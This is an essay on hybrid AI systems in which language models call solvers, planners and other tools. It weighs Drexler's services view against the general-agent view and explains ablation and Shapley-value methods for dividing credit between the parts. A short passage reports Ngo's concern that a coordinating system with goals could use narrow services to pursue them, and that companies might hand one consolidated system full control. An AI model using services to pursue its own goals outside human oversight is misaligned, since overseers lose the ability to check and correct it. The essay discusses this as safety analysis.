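# Who gets the credit when a general AI model works with specialist tools?

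## What are hybrid systems, and which two pictures of AI claim them?

A hybrid system, or composite, is an AI system in which a general model and at least one specialist tool work on the same task. A general model is a model that developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A specialist tool is a program or model for one kind of task, such as playing chess, drawing up a timetable that breaks no rules, or checking a proof. For example, a chatbot that passes an equation to an algebra program is a hybrid system, as is a geometry program that calls a language model when its own deductions don't produce a proof.

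Many of the best-known results in AI came from hybrid systems, and researchers disagree about what those results mean. Some expect general capability to come from many task-focused systems working together, while others expect it from a single system that can plan and act in almost any domain. Both camps can cite the same hybrid system as support, because the general model and the specialist tool each contributed something. Dividing the credit requires knowing what the parts are and how work passes between them.

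### The parts

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to follow instructions. Szeider (2026) explains in *Neurosymbolic AI* that the model keeps no memory between calls. The application around it resends the whole conversation at every turn, and that text, called the context, is the only record of what has happened so far. A user can therefore start a conversation with one model and finish it with another, and an experimenter can swap the model without changing the rest of the system.

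A chess engine such as Stockfish looks ahead through millions of possible sequences of moves, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. The top engines only play chess, and they have played it far better than any human for many years.

A solver takes a list of unknowns and a list of constraints, and returns either values that satisfy every constraint or a proof that no such values exist. Modern solvers for true-or-false variables routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal, and the conditions and effects of each available action, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Both need the problem in a formal language, and Szeider sees two obstacles to writing it that way. Almost anyone can describe a fair timetable in words, but very few people could write down the constraints that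 define "fair". Even a correct formulation can also run orders of magnitude slower than an expert's.

A code interpreter runs program text, usually in Python, and returns the output. Whether it counts as a specialist tool is debatable, since a program can do almost anything. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts or rejects it. Translating an ordinary statement or proof into that language is called formalization. Trained provers are models that some developers train specifically to write formal proofs. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and gives it memory and a work loop.

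### One tool call, step by step

Some jobs suit a program better than a language model. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI agents that use tools*, gives the example of a complicated equation that has no general formula for its solution. But a language model only produces text, so it has to call a tool by writing text in an agreed format.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates the convention with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question along with a weather tool's name, purpose and arguments, in this case a location. OpenAI's software inserts this description into the model's instructions, in a syntax the model was trained on. The model then outputs a short structured request containing the tool's name and the argument "Paris". The application reads the request, runs the weather program, and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees.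 It sends the question, the request and the result back to the model, which writes the sentence the user sees. If the task needs more information, the model can write another request instead, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer.

The model never runs the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives the tool's description and result, but not the code that produces the result.

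Szeider describes a case in which the tool does more than look something up. A user wants the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The language model writes the problem in MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems, asking for an ordering of nine different city numbers that starts with Vienna and makes the total distance as small as possible. With the start fixed, there are 40,320 possible orders. The model calls the solver, which returns a tour of 1,564 km and a flag confirming that no shorter one exists. The model then turns the list of numbers back into city names.

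The division of labour is less clean than it looks, because the solver's guarantee covers only the problem as the language model wrote it. Szeider's software parses each new line of the formulation and returns the exact position of any error so that the model can correct it. But a well-formed constraint that misstated what the user wanted would pass that check, and the solver would then find the provably best solution to the wrong problem.

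Anthropic's own practice makes the boundary between model and tool even harder to draw. The company has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tools, including a command line and a text editor, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than equivalent tools that developers design themselves. So part of the skill of using these tools is in the model. For web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the entire loop of tool calls and results on its own servers. A developer may send one question and, after several searches, get back one answer and a log of the calls.

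By default, the model's output determines whether a tool call happens. OpenAI also lets developers force a call or forbid all calls, and they can use these settings to run a removal test, in which they take out one component and measure how far performance falls.

In many research systems the model has no such choice, because the designers fixed the order of steps in advance. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one called LLM+P. The language model translates a planning problem from ordinary language into PDDL, the standard language for planners, and a planner named Fast Downward then works out the plan. Two other early systems, Logic-LM and LINC, translate logic puzzles for logic solvers in the same way. In all three systems, the language model only translates, and a separate program does all the searching for an answer.

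### When the specialist program runs the loop

A conventional program can also be in control and call the language model, as in StreamLLM, by Szeider and two colleagues. StreamLLM aims to speed up constraint solvers by finding "streamliners", extra constraints that shrink the space a solver has to search. A streamliner may rule out some valid solutions, as long as it leaves at least one that the solver can reach quickly.

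StreamLLM starts from a formulation of the problem and about 15 small practice instances. For roughly ten minutes, it prompts a language model for candidate streamliners and tests each one on the practice instances, discarding any that cause errors or slow the solver down. It includes the test results in the next prompt, except in every third round, to keep the proposals varied. It then runs the best three streamliners alongside the original formulation, so that a solution ruled out by a bad streamliner can still be found.

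On the Social Golfers problem, which assigns golfers to groups each week so that no two play together twice, the language model proposed using a simple formula to fix everyone's group in the second week. Instances that the solver had failed to finish in ten hours then took three minutes. The gains were much smaller on problems with little structure to exploit. The language model supplies guesses and the surrounding program tests them, so a poor guess wastes only a little computing time.

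Other programs call a language model for translation. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of online hate speech, describes a legal reasoning pipeline built around Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The language model turns a text into individual facts, and the Prolog engine applies the rules to them. In some systems of this type, human experts wrote the rules beforehand, which makes those experts a third contributor. Google DeepMind's mathematics systems AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof also belong to this group.

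### Kautz's notation

The computer scientist Henry Kautz gave these arrangements a notation in *The Third AI Summer* (2022). The part outside the brackets calls the part inside, so Neuro[Symbolic] means a neural network that calls a program that works with explicit symbols and rules, such as a solver.

In Symbolic[Neuro], as *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* restates it, a symbolic system breaks the problem down and delegates narrow subroutines to neural networks. The usual example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Its main routine is a tree search, and neural networks suggest moves and evaluate positions. Neuro[Symbolic] is the reverse: a neural network is the main routine and uses symbolic reasoning where the task requires it. StreamLLM is Symbolic[Neuro]. The Austrian tour comes close to Neuro[Symbolic], although its solver is outside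 the network and the harness passes messages between them. Kautz's later project, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, is on the Neuro[Symbolic] side. Its aim is to let large language models use formal reasoning tools, and its publications include a 2025 article by Kautz titled "Tools Are All You Need".

Real systems do not always fit one label. In LLM+P, a fixed script calls the language model and then the planner, so neither is inside the other; Kautz's full list has a separate entry for pipelines. The labels can also nest. Stockfish has used a small neural network to score positions since 2020, so a language model that calls Stockfish is something like Neuro[Symbolic[Neuro]]. The brackets show which part calls which, but not which part did the difficult work. A program that only runs a loop may do very little of it.

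### The services picture and the general-agent picture

The services picture comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that general capability can come from "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), without one general agent. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, yet only turn one text into another. Generality, on his account, belongs to the whole collection of services. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones, so the collection can grow to cover tasks that fall between existing services. He models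 this on human organizations. A company can do what no employee could do alone because its chemists, accountants and engineers each learned a different trade. He also thinks that separate components are easier to test and to check against one another. The picture also includes agents, as one kind of product among many.

The best-known statement of the general-agent picture is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute that published Drexler's report. Bostrom sorted advanced AI into oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, sovereigns that pursue long-range aims on their own, and tools. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the book, he counted an ordinary calculator as a narrow oracle with superhuman ability. He argued that these distinctions weaken as systems become broader and more powerful. In his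 view, anyone able to build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI, and a tool that searches powerfully enough for ways to reach a result will behave much like an agent that has the result as its goal. Readers of the book debated the argument about tools in *Superintelligence 16*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long defended the related view that planning toward an outcome draws on much the same ability in every domain, so a system good enough at the hardest problems will be a capable planner in general.

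Drexler argued against this second picture, but his version of it is narrower than the one most useful for discussing hybrid systems. He described a single opaque, self-modifying agent that contains all the machinery for acquiring new abilities. Today's language-model agents plan and act across many domains, but they mostly do not rewrite themselves while they work. A fairer version of the general-agent view is that advanced AI will mainly take the form of a single broadly capable system that plans and acts across domains, whether or not it improves itself.

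The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Drexler accepts that a complete and well-integrated set of services would amount to general artificial intelligence, but he rejects the assumption that such intelligence has to be one agent. He also concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. The dispute is therefore largely about how the ability is organized, and hybrid systems fall between the two positions.

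Well before chatbots called solvers, Drexler wrote that neural networks would come to use conventional software much as people do, for tasks such as physical modeling and symbolic mathematics. He could fairly describe a tool call as one service using another. Bostrom or Yudkowsky could describe the same call as an agent using a tool. When a chemist uses a calculator, we credit the chemist with the chemistry. Both descriptions fit what happens in the call, so choosing between them requires first agreeing on what each picture predicts.

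### "AI-complete" tasks

A hard enough task might seem to settle the matter. Researchers call a task AI-complete if solving it in full would take a machine with general, human-level intelligence. Bostrom applied the term to answering ordinary-language questions in every domain. Calling a task AI-complete implies that once a machine does it, general AI has arrived.

Many people once expected grandmaster chess to require something like general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a fast search and a scoring formula tuned for chess. Inferring general intelligence from that win would have been a mistake, but at least an easy one to see, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

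It is much harder to tell with a hybrid system. Suppose a language model and a solver together master a task that experts had thought AI-complete. Perhaps the task was never AI-complete, because it could be split into a translation step and a search step, and a narrow method could handle the search. Or perhaps the language model did the part that had led experts to call the task AI-complete, by understanding the request and choosing a sound formulation, while the solver saved it some labour. The Austrian tour is a far easier problem, but it also supports both accounts. A person would find the search tedious, but before language models, non-experts got stuck on writing down the constraints.

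Focusing on the translation step doesn't help either, because translation between human languages was for decades a stock example of an AI-complete problem and is also Drexler's stock example of a service.

Counting solved problems does not fully settle which part of a hybrid system deserves the credit. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reports on a system that proves properties of computer programs. On 323 problems that its first phase could not decide, a purely symbolic stage solved 75 without calling a language model. It solved the same 75 whichever language model came next, but the net benefit varied widely. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, adding the stage raised the total by only 36, because the language model itself then solved 39 fewer. The gain was 22 with Qwen2.5-7B and 15 with GPT-OSS-20B. It was zero with GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the four, because that model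 found the same proof steps unaided. Someone who saw only the Llama result would have credited the symbolic stage with dozens of problems that a stronger general model could solve without it.

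## What would each picture have to predict for a hybrid to count as evidence?

Both pictures predict that language models will call tools. Drexler forecast this years before chatbots did it, and people who expect one broadly capable agent assume it will use a solver whenever a solver helps. So when a new hybrid system solves a hard problem, supporters of either picture can truthfully say they expected something of the kind. The hybrid's success favours one picture only if it was more likely on that picture than on the other.

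### Two invented examples

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how much an observation should count:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the rival view is right. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a reader gives the two pictures equal odds and, for simplicity, ignores every other possibility. She learns that a language model and a solver have together produced a hospital timetable that earlier software had failed to produce. She would have put the chance of such a success at 95% if the services picture is right and 90% if the general-agent picture is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so her confidence in the services picture rises from 50% to 51%. Nine more such successes would add little.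 Multiplying ten such ratios would raise her confidence to 63%, but that treats the successes as independent, and after the first one she would expect the rest on either picture.

Suppose she lists ten kinds of work in which a model trained for the job beats the best general model. She thinks general models with the same tools have a 60% chance of overtaking the specialists in at least eight of them within two years if the general-agent picture is right, and a 15% chance if the services picture is right. If they do, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the general-agent picture, and her confidence in it rises from 50% to 80%. If they don't, her confidence falls from 50% to 32%, because she gave that outcome an 85% chance on the services picture and a 40% chance on the general-agent picture.

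The hard part in real cases is justifying the probabilities, which requires knowing what each side committed itself to.

### What Drexler's report rules out

Drexler disputed two common arguments that general agents are inevitable. The first is that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably become one, but he replied that automated research can improve AI without any system rewriting itself. The second is that a general agent would be too valuable not to build, but he replied that customers want particular services, such as a driven car or a proved theorem, and that no single service needs every ability at once. A developer who can produce any service on request has little to gain from combining them all in one agent.

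Neither an assistant that seems able to do everything nor the arrival of a true general agent would refute Drexler's prediction. The complete set of services that he equated with general intelligence includes one that presents all the others through a single seamless interface. He also thought that somebody would probably build a general agent anyway, unless others actively prevented it. His testable claims are about what lies behind the interface.

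He was bolder there, arguing that specialization has lasting advantages for machines as well as people, because many bodies of knowledge have little to do with one another. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system across all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. He based this partly on a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts developed their specialties during training, without anyone assigning them. But they were all parts of one network, so the example also shows how a single system can divide labour internally.

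Drexler also sketched how a collection of services could work together. He pictured every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering a region of that space. To match a task to a service, a system could represent both as vectors (lists of numbers) and compare their directions, commonly with cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. Search software could already find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. If a task fell into a gap between tiles, a slower and broader service would train a new model for it, backed by still broader services that do AI research.

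In this design, the system's range does not depend on the size of any one specialist, and the component that matches tasks to specialists can be quite simple. A frontier language model with a handful of tools is very different, because it combines one enormous model with a few small tools.

### How language models changed the argument

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler compared his report with what had happened since. He admitted that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex to build than services, and that general agents now looked more directly accessible than he had thought. Still, he judged that the services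 model fit the facts quite well. He wrote that "generality facilitates specialization," because developers adapt a general model to a role through further training or instructions, which he thought made the model cheaper, more reliable and better at the job.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the services picture harder to test. If a service can be a general model in a particular role, then a general model at the centre of a hybrid system isn't evidence for or against the picture.

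Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report in 2019, had already proposed a reading that allows for this. He took Drexler to mean that building task-general systems brings poor returns, but building general components brings good ones. An AI with a broad understanding of the world that people only ever ask to perform surgery would do worse than a system made for surgery. Google Translate does only one task, but its method is general. It uses neural networks trained on the whole translation task, rather than a more specialized system that parses each sentence before translating it. A language model is a general component when a developer adapts it to one role, and a task-general system when it handles whatever a user types.

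Shah also found it hard to get short-term predictions from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's view, because it mostly describes where AI ends up in the limit. That is a weakness when the evidence comes from present-day hybrids.

### Breadth and lumps

Yudkowsky (2017) did claim one concrete result for his side, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway gain by one AI system.) AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself. It used no human games and had one neural network instead of two. The economist Robin Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge and special-purpose components supplied by many companies. Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence against him because a simpler system had become stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge.

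Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thought only a broad set of skills would reveal much about what it takes to be good at a wide range of tasks. He also pointed out that anyone who counts the day of a breakthrough as evidence must count the uneventful days before it as evidence in the other direction. But he agreed that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, for example, would be relevant evidence.

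After GPT-3 came out, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialized algorithms without extra training for the task. This comes closer to what Hanson asked for than Go did, because one model showed skill at many things. Hybrid systems complicate the test because the harness and tools add complexity even if the network's design is simple. How much that matters depends on how much of the work the harness and tools do.

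In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguished two kinds of lump. An innovation lump is a single advance that puts one team far ahead. A task lump is a set of tasks that one system can do much more efficiently than several separate systems. Economists study a similar question when they ask why companies make some things and buy others. Companies tend to benefit from making something in-house when it needs tight coordination with their main decisions or when a useful contract for it is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller companies tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were too quick to assume large lumps in AI. He quoted one of them, Shah, who expected a single general agent to outperform a set of services at most tasks once someone could build one.

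Another critic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gave a plausible example of a task lump in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, drawn from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and he revised it as he wrote. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote the essay. He also argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services need similar faculties, combining the services would probably be more efficient.

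By Hanson's standard, a solver is easy to buy because the request is precise, the answer is compact, and the software can often check it. Both sides should expect separate components in such cases, so the success of these hybrids is weak evidence about tasks that don't divide cleanly, like Ngo's essay.

### What generality costs

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report had missed the economics of general models. He first imagined that automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so companies would start with the most profitable tasks and work slowly down the list. He then imagined a general model that costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch but $1.009 trillion with the general model, and a hundred cost $100 trillion from scratch but about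 $1.1 trillion with the general model. For *n* tasks, the general model's average cost per task is (999/*n* + 1) billion dollars.

The figures are hypothetical, but the argument holds as long as the shared cost is large and the cost of adaptation is small. Very little automation then happens until the general model exists, after which a great deal happens quickly. Because only a few companies can afford to build such a model, many apparently separate services would be built on the same few models.

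Barnett still expected some specialization, because general models cost more to run. A small model can translate acceptably, while a chief executive's job may benefit from as much generality as a company can buy. Whether a specialized model is worth developing depends partly on how often it is used. If a small model costs $1 million to develop and saves a tenth of a cent per call, it recovers that cost after a billion calls.

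Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give more weight to these running costs in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They revive Drexler's idea as "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They argue that a frontier model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers will build software to route each task to a suitable one. They add that even if frontier models become much cheaper, specialized models may still be slightly cheaper.

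That may well be right, but it means specialists could keep most of the market after losing their lead in ability. A company that sends routine invoices to a small model has shown that the small model is cheaper, which everyone in this dispute already accepts.

### Generality without agency

A system is general if it can do many kinds of task. It is an agent, in the sense that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky, if it pursues a goal over time and picks its own steps. A system can have either property without the other. A chess engine searches hard for a win but can do nothing else. A language model that answers one question on any subject and then stops is general but hardly an agent. So if a general model overtook every specialist, that would count against Drexler's 2019 expectations about specialization, but it would not show that the model had long-range goals.

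Ngo argued that the two are harder to separate in practice. Even if every service is narrow and bounded, an overseer has to combine them for new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans, and if it had goals, it could use the other services to reach them. He also expected companies to remove people from the process, because a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice adds nothing. A company might eventually let one consolidated system maximize shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

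The incentive could be strong in medicine too. Drexler wanted people to break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower tasks that they could check. Peter McCluskey, whose review Hanson quotes, thought the checking might delay cures by hours to months compared with an agent working alone.

None of this follows from a single tool call, and evidence for generality should be kept separate from evidence for agency. In 2025 and 2026, Drexler returned to a further dispute over whether many copies of one model amount to one agent.

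### Four predictions

The order of events is a poor test, because a wave of narrow automation before any general agent would surprise neither side. Drexler expected services to automate most work before anyone built a general agent. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to that claim, and thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system could do nearly all of them.

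The four tests below are more useful. They use the stricter 2019 version of the services picture, because the looser versions fit almost any result.

| What to test | Services picture | General-agent picture | A result that says little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained specialists against general models | Specialists keep their lead in most fields | General models catch up in one field after another | A chess engine still beats every language model at chess |
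| A stronger general model in the same harness | Gains mainly in the roles developers prepared it for | Gains on many unrelated tasks at once | Gains on a few similar benchmarks |
| Who fits the parts together | Engineers, or a simple matching service | The general model, even on unfamiliar tasks | The model picks the obvious tool from a short list |
| A tool's added value as models improve | It holds up or grows | It shrinks | It shrinks because scores are near 100% |

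**Specialists' lead.** For a fair comparison, both systems should have the same tools, similar computing budgets and general models of the same generation. The last condition matters because many specialists are now general models with extra training. If such a specialist wins, Drexler can credit the extra training and his opponents can credit the underlying model. Comparing the specialist with the same model before that training would show how much the training added. Chess is a poor test because a general agent that can call Stockfish does not need to out-calculate it. Tasks that require more judgement about what to try next, such as finding proofs, are better tests.

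**Exchanging the general model.** Benchmark scores already offer indirect evidence about the effect of a stronger general model. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation across a set of frontier benchmarks. That is as much variation as nine and a half separate benchmarks would contribute, whereas the largest component in random data would rarely match two. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, as we would expect if a stronger model improved performance on many tasks at once.

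There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a test of short programming problems and a test of hard general knowledge, although some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability score predicts benchmark results well, despite some specialization. It also cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics and is common among Claude models.

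These samples consist of language models, so they can't show whether a trained specialist would have done better. Developers also improve many skills between releases, which can make the skills strongly correlated even if they have little to do with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A much cleaner test would change the model and leave the harness and tools alone. Even then, the result would count mainly against Drexler's original expectation of separate systems. On Shah's reading, a better general component should improve many services at once, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

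**Integration.** Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent coordinates the work and writes the final summary, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Which picture this supports depends more on who divided up the work than on the list of agents, because all four could be the same model with different tools. If an engineer specified the division in advance, the example looks like ordinary software made of services. If the coordinating model worked it out for a kind of report it had never handled, the model supplied much of the general ability.

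Ngo expected the engineer's version to be uncompetitive. He argued that people do not understand the best ways to organize thought, so the interfaces they specify will lose to ones that a system learns. Drexler has a partial answer, because his services include coordinators. In 2023 he expected the most versatile ones to interpret people's intentions and direct other models. An experimenter could therefore keep the specialists and replace the coordinator with a weaker model or a simple matching program. If the reports stayed as good, coordination was the easy part, as the services picture predicts. If they got much worse on unfamiliar tasks, that would suggest the coordinator needed broad understanding of its own.

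A tool could add more or less value as the model using it gets stronger, because a stronger model may use the tool better but may also need it less if it can do the work itself. The result also depends on how the added value is measured. Suppose a tool raises a weak model's score from 20% to 60% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%. The gain falls from 40 points to 5, but in both cases the tool halves the number of failures. The comparison is clearer on tasks that even the strong model often fails.

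A tool that loses its value is stronger evidence than one that keeps it, provided the model now finds the same answers unaided. Continued value is weak evidence because a general agent would have good reason to keep using a helpful tool, as accountants do with calculators. In the software-verification study, the strongest model did find the same answers unaided, which favours the general-agent picture somewhat. But the study covered only one kind of task and four models, and the symbolic stage may still have been the more efficient way to solve those problems.

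## How can credit be divided between a model and its tools?

The usual way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it and see how much the score drops, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation. The software-verification study in effect included an ablation of its symbolic stage, and the drop depended on the language model. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) writes the loss from removing part *i* as *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* ∖ {*i*}), where *N* is the full set of parts, *N* ∖ {*i*} is that set without *i*, and *v* is the score a set of parts achieves. The test needs only one extra configuration per part, but the results are easy to misread when the parts depend on one another.

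### Why removal losses don't add up

In an invented example, a language model and a solver are given 100 scheduling tasks. The model alone solves 30, the solver alone solves the 10 that happen to arrive in a form it can read, and together they solve 90. Removing the model therefore reduces the number of solved tasks by 80, and removing the solver reduces it by 60. The two losses add up to 140, although the system solved only 90 tasks.

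Suppose for simplicity that the 30 tasks the model can do alone don't overlap with the 10 the solver can do alone. The other 50 need both, because the model must write down the constraints and the solver must do the search. Removing either one loses all 50, so the removal test counts them twice, and its total of 140 is 50 more than the 90 tasks solved.

The opposite error can occur when the parts can substitute for each other. If the model alone solved 80 tasks, the solver alone 70 and the two together 90, removing the model would lose 20 tasks and removing the solver would lose 10. Someone who saw only those losses might conclude that neither part contributed much, even though either could solve at least 70 tasks alone.

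### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in the early 1950s, for dividing the winnings of players who cooperate. Assemble the system one part at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each part adds when it joins. A part's Shapley value is its average over all the orders. The scheduling system has two orders:

| Order | Model adds | Solver adds | Total |
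|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Solver first | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55 | 35 | 90 |

The values now add up to 90. Each part gets credit for the tasks it can solve alone and for half of the 50 that need both, so the model gets 30 + 25 = 55 and the solver gets 10 + 25 = 35.

For *n* parts, the formula is

φᵢ(*v*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

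where φᵢ(*v*) is the Shapley value of part *i*. The sum runs over every set *S* of parts that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, *S* ∪ {*i*} is the same set with *i* added, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The second bracket is what *i* adds when it joins *S*. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two parts, that fraction is 1/2 in both cases.

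The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The parts' values add up to the full system's gain over having no parts. Parts that contribute identically get equal values, and a part that never changes the score gets zero. When two sets of tasks are pooled, each part's value on the combined set is the sum of its values on the two sets.

These are reasonable conditions for agreeing on a fair split, but they can't determine which part solved a task that needed both. The even split of the 50 shared tasks comes from treating the two parts alike, and no experiment could show that the solver did exactly half the work.

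The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parts. With *n* parts there are 2ⁿ combinations to score, so five parts need 32 scores and twenty need more than a million. *AgentSHAP* (2025), a method for valuing the tools an agent can call, therefore estimates the values from random samples. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out that such methods need scores for combinations that never occurred in use, so logs of a working product are not enough.

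### Shapley values for language-model agents

Some combinations barely work at all. For example, an agent without its language model has no part that can read the request. Researchers can avoid this problem with a replacement test, in which they swap a part for a stronger, weaker or narrower one.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, combined this idea with the Shapley value in a benchmark called CapaBench. They split an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection on failures. A small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, ran all four by default. The researchers replaced it with a stronger model in every possible combination of modules, 16 in all, and measured the success rate of each. A module counted as "missing" when the small model ran it. The benchmark has more than 1,500 tasks, ranging from shopping to theorem proving.

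Which module deserves the most credit depends on the task. On theorem proving, the agent succeeded 5.45% of the time when every module used the small model and 85.29% when every module used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The action module accounted for 66.0 percentage points of that 79.8-point gain, reflection for 6.9, reasoning for 5.7 and planning for 1.2. On operating-system tasks, reasoning accounted for 45.8 points of a 59.8-point gain and action for only 7.1.

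These figures divide credit among jobs inside the agent, all of which a language model performed. The proof assistants were available throughout, so the figures do not measure their contribution. The values also depend on the default model. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on robot tasks, 92% of the pairwise rankings of the test models stayed the same for reasoning, 86% for action and 58% for reflection, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance.

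*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) came closer to measuring a tool's value. It tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent on questions that require combining several facts. One part gave the model commands for searching and looking up text. The other four were prompts asking it to plan, keep notes, structure its reasoning and reflect. The score, from 0 to 1, measured word overlap with the correct answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177, or 70% of the total when all five values are counted as positive. Planning had a value of −0.029, which means that adding it lowered the score on average.

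However, the tool-use part also contained the command for submitting an answer. Agents without this part had no proper way to finish, and none scored above 0.1. Some of the credit given to tool use therefore belongs to the submit command.

In Liu's results, adding the structured-reasoning prompt to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, whereas adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. This reversal could be chance, but a single Shapley value could not show it even if it were real, because the value is an average.

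With the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, tool use alone raised the score from 0.101 to 0.369, a slightly bigger gain than the 8B model got, so access to outside information remained useful as the model improved. On Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five parts together scored 0.398, so the prompts on how to think added almost nothing. The submission command complicates the conclusion about outside information.

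### How the baseline can reverse a verdict

In the scheduling example, the solver alone solved only the 10 tasks that arrived in a form it could read. Suppose instead that a scheduling expert writes the constraints whenever the language model is absent, and the solver then solves 70. The model's Shapley value falls to (30 + 20)/2 = 25 and the solver's rises to (70 + 60)/2 = 65. The same hybrid still solves 90 tasks, but the model's share of the credit falls from more than half to just over a quarter.

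Either baseline can be sensible. A company that already employs the expert should use the second one when deciding whether to buy the language model. But that baseline includes the expert's work in the solver's score, so it is a poor measure of what the solver can do unaided.

The same problem arises in studies of agent harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks. A model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across harnesses, while scores within a harness varied by only 2.5 to 5 points across models. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores (their average squared distance from the mean) as the model did.

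The models and harnesses they chose to compare helped produce that ratio. They picked the three models because a coding leaderboard ranked them close together, and they removed features such as retries and error recovery from their weakest harness. They also report that six of nine comparisons reversed the ranking of two models, but three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one more task solved in 200 attempts.

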